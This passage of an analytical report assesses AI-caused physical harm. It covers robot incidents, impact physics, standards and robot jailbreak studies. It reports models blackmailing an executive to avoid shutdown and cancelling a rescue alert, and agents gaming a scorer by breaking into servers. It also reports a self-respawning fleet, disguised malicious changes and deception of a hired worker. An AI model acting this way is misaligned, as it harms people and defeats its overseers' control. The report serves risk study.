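The other case, in an electronics shop in the Russian city of Saratov, looks more like anger. A customer shoved a humanoid robot called Syoma, which then moved towards him and made kicking motions until staff stopped it. Social media users compared it to *The Terminator*. Adevărul notes that the video doesn't show the robot decided to attack. Its makers could have programmed a response to being pushed, or someone could have been steering it remotely.

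Other incidents look like control faults. A robot in a California restaurant moved uncontrollably, hit a table and sent dishes and food flying towards the diners. In 2025, a humanoid hanging from a stand began thrashing its arms and legs. Its owner said his team had switched on its full-body movement program while its feet were off the ground. A program that relies on contact with the floor may keep making larger corrections without it. The resulting movements look violent but are not a reaction to the people nearby.

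An investigator can't tell from video alone whether a robot malfunctioned or chose to hurt someone. They would need the robot's records to find out whether an operator was sending commands, whether the movement came from a stored routine, and whether the software had detected the person before the robot moved. No public account of these incidents includes such records, so none is good evidence that a robot chose to hurt someone.

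Humanoid makers say they know of no case in which one of their robots killed or seriously hurt someone, according to Mint. They have a commercial interest in saying so, but even if they are right, the record is too short to be reassuring. If about 150,000 industrial robots were at work in the United States on average between 1992 and 2017, the 41 deaths amount to about one a year for every 95,000 robots. At that rate, 10,000 humanoids would kill someone about once a decade. Even if humanoids were ten times as dangerous, there would be about a one in three chance that 10,000 of them would kill no one in a given year.

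### The lawsuit against Figure AI

The most serious public allegation about a humanoid's strength comes from Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure AI, a Californian robot maker. He sued the company in federal court on 21 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his claim that Figure dismissed several of his safety proposals to get a robot to market quickly, and that it fired him days after he raised concerns with executives.

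Gruendel says he warned executives that the robots were strong enough to "fracture a human skull". He also says a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door, according to The Rundown Robotics. Figure denies wrongdoing and says it fired him for poor performance, as Notebookcheck's *Whistleblower lawsuit claims Figure AI robots have the strength to fracture skulls* reports.

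The damage to the refrigerator is weak evidence for the claim about skulls. Refrigerator doors usually have a thin steel skin over soft insulation, and a hard corner can cut thin metal without much force. Figure's former head of safety should know what its robots could do, but he is also suing the company. A court could decide why Figure fired him without deciding how dangerous its robots are. Measurements of how hard the robot hits would be much better evidence than either side's statements.

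### How hard a robot arm hits

A robot's speed and effective mass give an estimate of how hard it hits. Effective mass is the mass a person feels at the point of contact, and it is usually less than the robot's total mass because the joints let part of the machine keep moving.

Take an arm with an effective mass of 4 kg, moving at 3 metres per second. Its kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed:

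½ × 4 × 3² = 18 joules

If the person's body stops the arm within 1 cm, the average force is the energy divided by the stopping distance:

18 ÷ 0.01 = 1,800 newtons

This force is roughly the weight of a 180 kg object, though it lasts less than a hundredth of a second. Speed matters more than mass because doubling the speed quadruples the energy. Padding reduces the force by increasing the stopping distance.

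| Speed of the 4 kg arm | Stopping distance | Energy | Average force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 1 cm | 0.125 J | 12.5 N |
| 1 m/s | 1 cm | 2 J | 200 N |
| 3 m/s | 1 cm | 18 J | 1,800 N |
| 3 m/s | 5 cm | 18 J | 360 N |

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has published limits for robots that work next to people, based largely on when contact starts to hurt. The limits for the chest are 280 newtons for a brief blow and 140 newtons for a steady push. ISO sets no permitted value for a brief blow to the head because designers are supposed to prevent one. The force from the arm in the example is more than six times the chest limit, and it would still be too high with 5 cm of padding.

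A blow can exceed a pain limit without causing a serious injury. In experiments on cadavers, cheekbones broke at about 900 newtons and foreheads at about 4,000. An average force of 1,800 newtons could break a cheekbone but would probably not break a forehead, although the peak force is higher than the average. If the resistance rises steadily as the skin and bone give way, the peak is twice the average, or 3,600 newtons, which is close to the figure for the forehead. A hard edge would do more damage than a flat palm at the same force.

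Gruendel's claim is therefore physically plausible. An arm with the same effective mass would reach an average of 4,000 newtons at about 4.5 metres per second. Whether Figure's robots can hit someone at that speed depends on their motors and software limits. Other makers avoid the problem by building weaker machines. According to Mint, Brad Porter, who runs Cobot, says its wheeled robots move at walking speed and don't have a crushing grip.

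The calculation covers only a blow to someone who is free to move away. If a robot traps a person against a wall, its motors keep pushing after the arm has stopped, so even a slow robot can be dangerous. In 25 of the 41 deaths that Layne found, the person was caught in or compressed by equipment.

### Standards for robots that can fall over

An emergency stop button makes most industrial robots safer because they stay where they are when the power goes off. A two-legged robot needs power to balance, so cutting it can make the robot fall on the person who pressed the button. Some humanoids weigh nearly 200 pounds, or about 90 kg. If such a robot's centre of mass is 90 cm above the floor, a fall releases about 800 joules, more than 40 times the energy of the arm in the example. Only part of that energy would reach a person underneath, but the robot could still crush them.

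Some makers have tried to solve this problem through design. The German company Neura says its 80 kg humanoid tries to regain its balance after a fault and, if it can't, collapses onto itself like a demolished building. This method depends on the robot's software working during the fault. Dexmate, a Californian company, puts its robot's heavy parts in a wheeled base, which keeps the robot upright even when everything is switched off.

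Existing standards don't fully cover walking robots in factories. According to a proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, the standard for industrial robots doesn't address the risks of moving around, the one for driverless trucks excludes machines that have to balance, and the one for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites. The latest edition of the industrial robot standard (ISO, 2025) also doesn't apply where the public has access.

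A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill the gap. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it and hope to publish it around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026). ISO's committee draft covers self-balancing robots only in workplaces closed to the public, and leaves household robots to other standards. It would not have applied to the best-known incidents, which happened in the amusement park, the restaurant and the shop.

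In August 2026, China's industry ministry proposed creating at least 100 standards for humanoid robots by 2028, including ways to grade their abilities and a unique identifier for each robot. The identifier would help investigators find out which robot was involved in an accident and what software it was running. Standards are usually voluntary, so their effect depends on whether customers, insurers and governments require them.

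### Whether AI models refuse harmful orders

A robot that can injure someone is less dangerous if its AI model refuses to harm people. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, at King's College London, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Birmingham, tested for such refusals in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024). The study used chatbots available in December 2023, although many news reports treated it as new when a journal published it in 2025.

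The researchers told each chatbot that it controlled a robot with arms and a vision system, though they used no real robot. They then asked it whether each task on a list was acceptable and how feasible it was. The list included 31 harmful tasks, such as stealing and blackmail. HuggingChat rated ten of the harmful tasks acceptable, ChatGPT eight, Gemini three and Microsoft's CoPilot one. All four accepted a harmful task that involved taking a mobility aid away from its user without permission.

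The chatbots were more likely to reject a crime when the prompt named it than when the prompt described it. All four rejected "sexual predation", but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. This matters for robots because a malicious user will describe the movements they want without naming the crime. The models also approved roughly twice as many harmful tasks when the researchers asked only whether each task was feasible as when they also asked whether it was acceptable.

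Every model failed the study's strict standard, under which accepting one harmful task counted as failure. That standard is sensible for deciding whether to sell a robot, but it doesn't estimate how often a robot would obey a harmful order. The researchers also ran each prompt only once, and a chatbot may answer the same prompt differently the next time. The counts are probably out of date, but the difference between names and descriptions may last longer because it comes from how people phrase requests.

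SafeAgentBench, a test first published in December 2024, gave AI agents 750 tasks to carry out in a simulated home, many of them hazardous to people or property. Even the most cautious agent refused only 10% of the hazardous tasks that came with detailed instructions. The models tested are old, however, and many of the hazards are household accidents, such as fires, rather than violence.

Researchers have also made real robots obey harmful orders. In 2024 a team at the University of Pennsylvania wrote a program that rephrased forbidden requests until a robot's language model accepted them. It succeeded with every harmful task the team tried on three systems, including a commercial robot dog. Carrying out an attack is harder than accepting the order, because the robot still has to find the person, reach them and hit them hard enough to injure them.

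### Robots under hostile control

An attacker who controls a robot's motors doesn't need to manipulate its AI model. In September 2025, security researchers disclosed a flaw in several walking robots made by the Chinese company Unitree, including humanoids. The flaw let an attacker within wireless range take full control of a robot, which could then have infected others nearby. Robot safety researchers have studied such flaws less than collisions. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with cybersecurity.

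In 2024 hackers took over Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in several American cities, shouted racist abuse through their speakers and used one to chase a pet dog. The owners were frightened but unhurt, because a vacuum cleaner is too small and slow to do much damage. Hostile control of a civilian robot therefore counts as observed, as does control of a walking robot in a test. Deliberately injuring someone with a hijacked humanoid counts only as buildable, since no public case combines a hostile hijacking with a walking robot.

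Such an attack would rarely be the easiest way to hurt a particular person. The attacker would need a robot with an exploitable flaw in the same room as the victim, with a charged battery and nobody close enough to stop it. A flaw shared by a whole fleet is the greater danger. The French refrigeration attack worked because hundreds of shops used similar controllers, and a popular humanoid could have the same weakness in thousands of homes or warehouses. Many heavy robots falling or swinging their arms at the same time could injure people without any skilful movement. Few humanoids work near people today, so there would probably be few victims, but the number would grow with the number of robots.

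A separate control that limits a robot's speed and force would protect people from both accidents and hackers, as long as an intruder can't change it through the connection used to control the rest of the robot. A limit stored in the robot's main software offers much less protection, because someone who takes over that software can remove it.

### Harm that nobody ordered

There is no well-documented public case in which a civilian robot injured someone because its AI model chose to use force without being told to. However, a robot's model could choose a harmful method because it seemed useful for its task, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. For example, a hospital robot told to clear a corridor quickly might pull a walking frame away from a patient who is leaning on it. The patient could fall and break a hip, even though neither the hospital nor the robot aimed to hurt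 anyone.

This scenario is technically possible. AI models have chosen harmful methods in software, and some robots are strong enough to move a walking frame, but nobody has shown the whole sequence on a real machine outside a staged test. The risk depends partly on how developers train the robot. If they reward it for a clear corridor and the simulated patients never fall, its training won't teach it to leave the frame alone.

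To injure people for a purpose of its own, rather than through a bad choice of method, a robot would need a model that formed that aim and kept to it, and a body that could complete a long series of steps in unfamiliar places. Such an attack remains speculative, and current robots' difficulty with ordinary housework suggests that the physical part alone would be hard.

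## Whether an AI system could wage a campaign of its own

An AI system with a harmful aim could act without a robot body by breaking into computers or paying someone to act for it. In the scenario closest to science fiction, such a system keeps itself running and attacks people for weeks or months without orders from anyone.

Suppose a port gives an AI agent the job of reducing delays. The agent finds that strikes cause the longest delays and starts sending threats to union officials. So far it has only chosen a cruel method for a goal that people set. The port then cancels the job, but a copy of the agent on someone else's computer keeps threatening people for three months. Nobody is giving it that goal any more, so the copy can now choose its own aim.

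A campaign like this needs six things:

| Requirement | Closest public evidence | Grade of the full requirement |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful aim that lasts for months | OpenAI's agents spent five days on a shared effort to get a better test score | Speculative |
| Computing power | The same agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers | Buildable |
| Money | Agents have stolen credentials, and people resell stolen access to computers | Buildable |
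| Copies that survive attempts to delete them | Models have completed separate steps of copying themselves in tests | Buildable |
| Secrecy from people who are searching | Agents went unnoticed for weeks when few people were looking | Speculative |
| People or machines to act in the physical world | Models have deceived people in tests | Buildable |

The campaign as a whole is speculative, because no AI system has shown a lasting harmful aim or an ability to hide for months from a determined search.

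### Why a chess robot might resist shutdown

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made the best-known argument that AI systems could become dangerous without hostile instructions. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that even a robot built to play chess would be dangerous unless its makers took special precautions. The robot can't win games while it is switched off, so if it plans well enough, it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. It also has a reason to take over other machines, because more computing power would improve its play, and to copy itself, so that the copies could keep playing if somebody destroyed the original.

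The philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the argument into two claims in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis is that high intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very capable system need not have humane ones. His instrumental convergence thesis is that many different final goals give reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence, keeping the final goal unchanged and acquiring resources. Like the chess robot, the port's agent has a reason to avoid deletion, because it can't reduce delays once it has been deleted.

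An agent's particular goal may not matter much to whether it avoids shutdown. Suppose an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be best for the agent's goal, only one goal in ten favours shutdown. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general result of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

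But developers train a model towards particular behaviour rather than picking its goals at random, and they can reward it for stopping when told to. Turner's proof also covers agents that always choose the best action for their goal, which trained models often don't. The count is a good reason to test whether an agent accepts shutdown, but it isn't an estimate of how many real agents would resist.

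*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, makes a narrower version of the argument. It depends less than some others on AI systems improving themselves extremely fast, or on one system coming to dominate the world. Carlsmith is concerned with systems that have advanced abilities, make plans, and model the world well enough to represent what they would gain from power over people. This excludes devices like thermostats, which have a goal of sorts but no model of the people who could turn them off.

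### Objections to the argument

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think this picture ignores how organisations adopt technology. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that nobody would give an agent control of something important before it had worked well in less important settings. An agent that took its orders too literally or lacked common sense "would fail these earlier tests". The port would presumably notice during a trial that its agent was threatening people. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes a disaster by pursuing something its makers did not intend, by far the most speculative risk they discuss.

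Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the essay, says they would instead treat AI safety like cybersecurity, as a continuous search for particular weaknesses. They don't expect anyone to find a final method for making a model safe in every situation.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a research group that expects much faster change, disputes six of the essay's claims. These include the claims that outside controls can be enough without making the AI's own goals safe, and that "speculative" risks deserve a lower priority. The disagreement is partly about human behaviour, since controls work only if companies use them.

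The events of July 2026 support both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor's remedy seems sound, because monitors that OpenAI already had might have caught its agents. But OpenAI had left those monitors off, so Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in careful deployment seems less justified. GPT-5.6 Sol had also passed enough tests for OpenAI to sell it, and it still joined the attack. Tests should catch most clumsy agents, but they are poor at catching a model that behaves well whenever it recognises that it is being tested.

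Another objection is that trained models have no goals that could last for months. A model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, and each run starts from the text that the surrounding program supplies. When the run ends, only what the model saved remains. A Lawfare article described the models of 2025 as "not very goal oriented" but still took their misbehaviour in tests seriously.

This objection is strong against the idea of a single machine that stays hostile over time, but weaker against a group of agents that keep notes, because a new agent can read what an earlier one was trying to do. Copies of a model also share the tendencies they acquired in training, so thousands of them may respond to the same note in the same way.

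Those tendencies carry over from training into use. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who helped investigate the July intrusion, explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast why a model would work so hard for a score that no longer affects its training. A model that made an effort only during training would be useless to customers, so its developer would discard it and try again. Developers therefore select models that persist. This explains why a model would persist in an assigned task, but it is no reason to expect persistent hostility.

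### Blackmail and the locked server room

In 2025 Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* experiment tested what 16 models would do if they faced shutdown or had a goal that conflicted with their employer's. The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. In the best-known scenario, the model reads a company's emails and finds that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down at 5 p.m. that day. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote to him, threatening to tell his wife and superiors about the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

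Other developers' models behaved similarly. Fortune (2025) reports blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stresses that prompts written for one model worked unchanged on the others. This makes it unlikely that a quirk in one company's training caused the result.

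In a more extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen, and an automatic alert had gone out to the emergency services. The model's job included cancelling alerts it judged unimportant. Most of the models cancelled this one in at least some runs, although Willison calls the scenario "particularly contrived".

The blackmail scenario was contrived too. Anthropic gave the model a threat, a secret and a deadline within a few emails. The 96% blackmail rate in this test is not an estimate of how often an office assistant would blackmail its employer. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such case in real use, in a passage reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026).

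The models may also have treated the scenario as fiction. In one variant, Claude Opus 4 had to consider whether the situation was real before acting. It used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This weakens the explanation that the model was playing along, although what a model writes about its situation is imperfect evidence of why it acted.

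Omohundro's argument fits the result, since a model that no longer runs can't pursue its goal. Imitation also fits, because models learn from human writing, which is full of threatened characters who fight back. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but the danger to the man in the server room is the same under either one.

The short runs are a bigger limitation when judging whether a model would sustain a campaign for months. The models faced a single crisis, and nobody tested whether they would still be pursuing the executive a week later. The experiment shows that models can choose seriously harmful means to avoid shutdown, but it is weak evidence that they have lasting aims.

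Anthropic says that its models since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, no longer resort to blackmail in this test. That is encouraging, but the scenario had been famous for months by then, and newer models may have learned to recognise it. A test with an unfamiliar scenario would be better evidence, and so is how agents behave in unscripted situations.

### Cotra's reading of the July intrusion

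Cotra thinks the attack on Hugging Face might be the clearest warning people ever get, and OpenAI has also called it a "warning shot". Cotra gives three reasons for finding the agents' behaviour much more worrying than earlier cheating.

Her first reason is how long it lasted. Until recently, a typical reward hack took minutes, such as finding a file of tests and editing it. In the most ambitious case METR had previously described, an agent accidentally crashed part of the service that supplied its tasks, then spent a few hours trying to hack into METR to restore it. In July, the agents worked on research projects for days, some of which would have needed longer to succeed.

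She also points out that they collected resources without a definite use for them. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the motives of 100 attackers that joined in the busiest hour. An attacker could have several motives:

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Attackers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Gain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
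| Explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these labels in detail. If the labels are roughly right, many agents were gathering access because it might be useful later, as instrumental convergence would predict. Nearly all of them still connected that access to the scorer.

The third reason is that agents took risks for one another, within limits. One agent proposed a kind of risky experiment and prepared to run a version itself, but backed out minutes before submitting its work because the likely benefit to the others was too small.

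The agents argued and duplicated work, but they also found ways to coordinate. The one that started the message board later passed its notes to another agent that had the same task and more time left. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, the agents introduced digital signatures, which let a reader check who wrote a message. At least 19 agents had published the keys needed to check their signatures by 13 July, and they sent 429 signed messages.

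On 19 July, agents running on a different model found the earlier agents' board and continued their project. Cotra, relying on OpenAI's report, says the new agents worked out how to replace an impossible test program with an easier one, which the earlier agents had failed to do. This is the best available evidence against the claim that AI agents can't keep pursuing a goal. It shows that agents can pass a goal to later agents through written records, even though each agent exists only for a limited time.

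There is no comparable evidence of lasting hostility. Cotra says the agents barely thought about humans. When Hugging Face revoked their access, the agents that Wijk and colleagues quote waited for it to be restored, looked for other credentials or told other agents that the route no longer worked. None of the quoted agents proposed to punish the company. The investigators did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, so their report can't rule that out.

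### Readings that see only cheating

Several commentators think that words such as "rogue" have misled the public. The computer scientist Cal Newport argues that there was no rogue agent, because systems in ExploitGym are designed to get round restrictions and break into servers (Newport). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, told Fortune that the model followed its goal in an unexpected way but "didn't deviate from that fundamental goal". Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that the real lesson is that self-serving hype steers regulators towards the wrong fixes.

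Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about the agents' aim, because they were still trying to pass OpenAI's test. But an assigned goal can lead to serious harm, and stressing that the goal was assigned can make the incident sound safer than it was. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* accepts that the AI was "in some sense" only doing what OpenAI told it to, but still counts the incident as a misaligned AI going rogue.

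Newport's explanation is less convincing, because one of OpenAI's agents had also tried to break out while filling in a spreadsheet. Cotra thinks the fact that the tasks were impossible mattered more than their subject. She admits this is unproven, because the main model was no longer available and the investigators couldn't repeat the test with other kinds of impossible task.

The bigger disagreement is about future agents. Cotra expects more capable agents to have a strong incentive to set up a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that no person launched and nobody monitors. The July agents had fixed budgets and, as far as she knows, no permission to start new agents. She thinks they probably would have started some if they could. She also thinks that by early 2027 agents will quite likely be able to keep a rogue deployment hidden unless AI companies greatly improve their security.

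She is concerned that such a group, with large amounts of computing power close at hand, could recruit each new model its developer trains and interfere with the company's monitoring. This is a coherent account of how cheating on a test could lead to something much worse, but at each stage the agents would have to keep the same purpose while the models change. The handover on 19 July is a small example of that, though it lasted days and concerned the same test.

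Some people have speculated beyond the evidence. The Peak quotes the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, as writing that it is "totally consistent with public evidence" that agents set up persistent deployments inside OpenAI after 12 July. That evidence is also consistent with the agents having set up none. A record of an agent running without an authorised launch would support his suggestion, but nobody has published one.

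Cotra's other prediction would be easier to test. She suspects that the July agents would have put the same effort into deceiving people if the ExploitGym paper had described human reviewers instead of an automatic check. Researchers could give similar agents two versions of such a paper and compare their behavior.

### Copies, computers and money

A campaign that depends on one company's computers ends when the company switches them off. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore tests the separate steps a model would need to take to copy itself: obtaining computing power or money, getting hold of a model's weights, starting the copy on another machine and keeping it running. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), AISI says the best models' success rate on these tests rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025.

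The tests took place in controlled, simplified settings, and the 60% success rate was for individual tasks, not a complete escape. If each of the four steps worked 60% of the time and the results were independent, all four would work in about 13% of attempts. That rate would be higher if the agent could retry failed steps and lower if it faced defenders. The models were also told to attempt the tasks, so the scores don't measure how often a model would try to copy itself unprompted.

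A model's size is also an obstacle. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours, during which the company could notice the traffic. Just holding it in memory takes 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, the bill is about $19,000 a month.

Thieves have stolen far more computing power than that, so the price alone wouldn't stop a capable agent. Keeping the chips for months is harder, since an owner or a bank can cut off access as soon as someone notices the theft. An agent could instead use a much smaller open-weight model, which is freely available and needs only one chip. Cotra suggests that agents inside an AI company might start copies of such a model elsewhere as helpers. These copies would be easier to hide and replace, but less capable.

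The July intrusion included something that resembled self-replication. According to Hugging Face's technical report, as quoted by Patel, the agents built a "self-respawning fleet" across 11 machines, so deleting their programs there would not have been enough. Hugging Face had to wipe and rebuild one of its main clusters. But these programs carried out commands for models running at OpenAI, and the attack faded once most of those runs had ended. The fleet is therefore evidence that agents can persist on a victim's computers, but it doesn't show that a model could survive without its developer's computers.

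### Staying hidden while attacking people

OpenAI's agents went unnoticed for weeks largely because few people were looking, and people noticed them when they conspicuously took over a research cluster. At Hugging Face, however, one agent gave a malicious software change an innocent-looking description, which suggests that agents can disguise their actions when a human reviewer is an obvious obstacle.

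Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to read most of the records. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and often adopted the attackers' point of view. The investigators found no case in which the model lied to them, but they could not rule it out. Investigators can reduce this risk by having an unrelated model check the same records.

These problems matter most for agents that stay quietly inside a company, but the victims of the port's agent would report its threats to the police. Every message would have to come from some account, and every physical attack would leave evidence. An AI system that frightened the public for months would give investigators a reason to look for it, and more people would join the search as the harm grew.

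### Human hands

The agent could probably find people to act for it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) reports that a Claude agent engaged in social engineering (tricking people into helping an attacker) during a cyber test permitted by AISI. In an earlier test, described by OpenAI in 2023, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight to get a hired worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Researchers had helped it use the hiring website.

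People already commit violent crimes for employers they never meet. In March 2024, men working for Russia's Wagner Group set fire to a warehouse in east London. Wagner had recruited their ringleader through the messaging app Telegram. An AI agent with money and a convincing identity could order an attack the same way, although there is no well-documented case of one doing so. The method has weaknesses. In the London case, the police caught the men and the courts convicted them. A hired attacker can also tell others about the job, keep the money without doing it, or turn out to be a police officer.

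Robots would not betray the agent, but few are available and they still struggle with housework. Even an agent that attacked only through computers would depend on unwitting help from the technicians who replace broken chips and cooling pumps and the power station crews who keep the electricity on. A campaign against a few union officials could leave all these people at work, but one against humanity in general would disrupt the work the agent needs to keep running, unless machines had already taken over those jobs.

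## How to estimate the likelihood

Nobody can measure the probability of an AI attack directly, but estimating each of the five links separately shows which guess matters most. The aim determines how many people try, and ability and access determine how many get in. The route determines how many intruders reach equipment that can do harm, and the time available determines how many do harm before somebody stops them.

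### From attempts to events

The expected number of harmful events in a year is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of getting through each later stage:

events a year = attempts × P(entry) × P(control, given entry) × P(damage, given control)

"Given" means each chance applies only to attackers who got through the previous stage. For example, the second chance is the share of successful intruders who reach control equipment, not the share of all attackers who do.

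Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year to sabotage power companies. All the figures here are invented:

| Stage | Chance | Attempts remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | | 1,000 |
| Entry | 10% | 100 |
| Reaching control equipment | 2% | 2 |
| Physical damage | 5% | 0.1 |

With 1,000 attempts a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing damage, the average is 0.1 damaging events a year, or one every ten years. The chance that all 1,000 attempts fail is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90.5%, so the chance of at least one damaging event in a given year is about 9.5%.

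The starting number depends on the scenario. If nobody orders the attack, the starting number is the number of agent runs multiplied by the share in which the agent attacks something outside its task. Ten million runs with one such attack per million would give ten attempts. That share can vary widely, since OpenAI reports that its product settings could cut the tendency by a factor of more than 100. For an army's autonomous weapons, people supply the goal and the access, so the estimate depends mostly on how many weapons they launch and how often a weapon picks the wrong target.

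### More attempts without more skill

With 10,000 attempts instead of 1,000, the power companies would average one event a year. Some years would have several events and others none, so the chance of at least one in a given year would be about 63%.

AI agents could cause this increase even if they were worse than human hackers, because one attacker can run hundreds of them. If 10,000 attempts each had a 5% chance of entry, they would still cause an average of 0.5 events a year, which means about a 39% chance of at least one event in a year.

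*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses a similar formula but also multiplies by the harm each successful attack does, then subtracts the harm that would have happened without AI. In the power company example, AI would be responsible for 0.9 of the one event a year, because the other 0.1 would have happened anyway. The paper's cyber model holds the harm per successful attack fixed. This is reasonable if AI only helps attackers hit the same kinds of target more often, but it makes the estimate too low if AI helps them find more damaging targets.

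If attackers run out of suitable targets, ten times as many attempts will cause less than ten times the damage. If only 200 power companies have weak defences, for example, many of the extra attempts will fail against the same defences that stopped earlier ones. The number of suitable targets is therefore often a better guide to the likely damage than the number of attempts.

### Shared causes

The 9.5% figure assumes the attempts are independent. A flaw in a widely used controller would break that assumption, because an attacker who found it could hit many sites at once. If damage always came in batches of ten sites, one batch a century would still average 0.1 events a year. But the chance of any damage in a given year would be only 1%, and the damage would be ten times as widespread when it came. The French refrigeration attack was such a batch, hitting about 700 sites in one night.

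The stages can also share a cause, such as the attacker's skill. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 attempts come from an expert team with a 90% chance of entry and a 50% chance at each of the next two stages. That team alone would cause 20 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 4.5 events a year. If the other attackers were unskilled enough, the average chances across all 1,000 attempts could still be 10%, 2% and 5%. Multiplying 1,000 attempts by those averages would give 0.1 events a year, which is about 45 times too low. This happens because the calculation uses the average attacker's chance of reaching control equipment, although the attackers who reach it are mostly experts.

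*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) leaves such dependencies to future work. It also describes a problem with estimating the risk of attacks that nobody could attempt without AI. The number of attempts before AI is zero, and multiplying zero by any improvement still gives zero. Estimating the risk therefore requires a direct guess at how many people would try such an attack.

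A range is better than a single figure because it shows how uncertain the estimate is. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a method in which experts estimate each factor and how unsure they are about it. A computer then draws a random value for each factor, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to show the spread of results. Suppose the chance of entry is between 3% and 30%, the chance of then reaching control equipment is between 0.5% and 8%, and the chance of then causing damage is between 1% and 25%. With 1,000 attempts a year, the lowest values give one event in about 670 years and the highest give six events a year. The simulation can show how rarely all three factors are extreme at once, but it can't correct a range that the experts got wrong.

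### What forecasters expect

From 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed people on how likely an AI-driven event was to kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* was 62% among AI experts, 70% among superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in forecasting contests), and 35% among the general public.

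Experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happened, there was a 25% chance it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying the experts' medians gives roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035, but this is only an approximation because the medians come from different questions.

These estimates cover more than attacks by AI, and could include a software mistake that crashed a passenger train. The causes that forecasters named most often were errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate human use of AI as a weapon.

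FRI also asked about a catastrophe "directly caused by AI" in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. This is the closest question to loss of control, though the wording doesn't separate it from misuse. The median expert's answer depended on how fast AI improves by 2030:

| AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
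| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Medians hide a lot of disagreement. In a post written with FRI, Hadshar describes a 2022 tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts debated such risks for months. The median AI expert put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions settled within about a year, so their record is weaker evidence about 2100.

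A survey of 272 experts in late 2025 produced much higher figures. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports an average 21% chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks by late 2030, if companies and governments add no new safeguards. The 95% confidence interval, 15.1% to 27.5%, describes uncertainty about that average rather than the range of individual answers. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. The category combines malware with autonomous, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so the 21% isn't an estimate for cyberattacks or autonomous weapons alone.

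The panel also gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 85%. They overlap, so the implied chance is lower, but it is still hard to reconcile with FRI's result of about 16% by 2031 for an event that might kill only 50 people. The two surveys asked different people, and only the 272 experts could count intangible harms such as the collapse of democratic norms. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as a summary of beliefs, not calibrated frequencies. FRI's figures deserve more weight for estimating physical attacks because deaths and dollars are easier to count.

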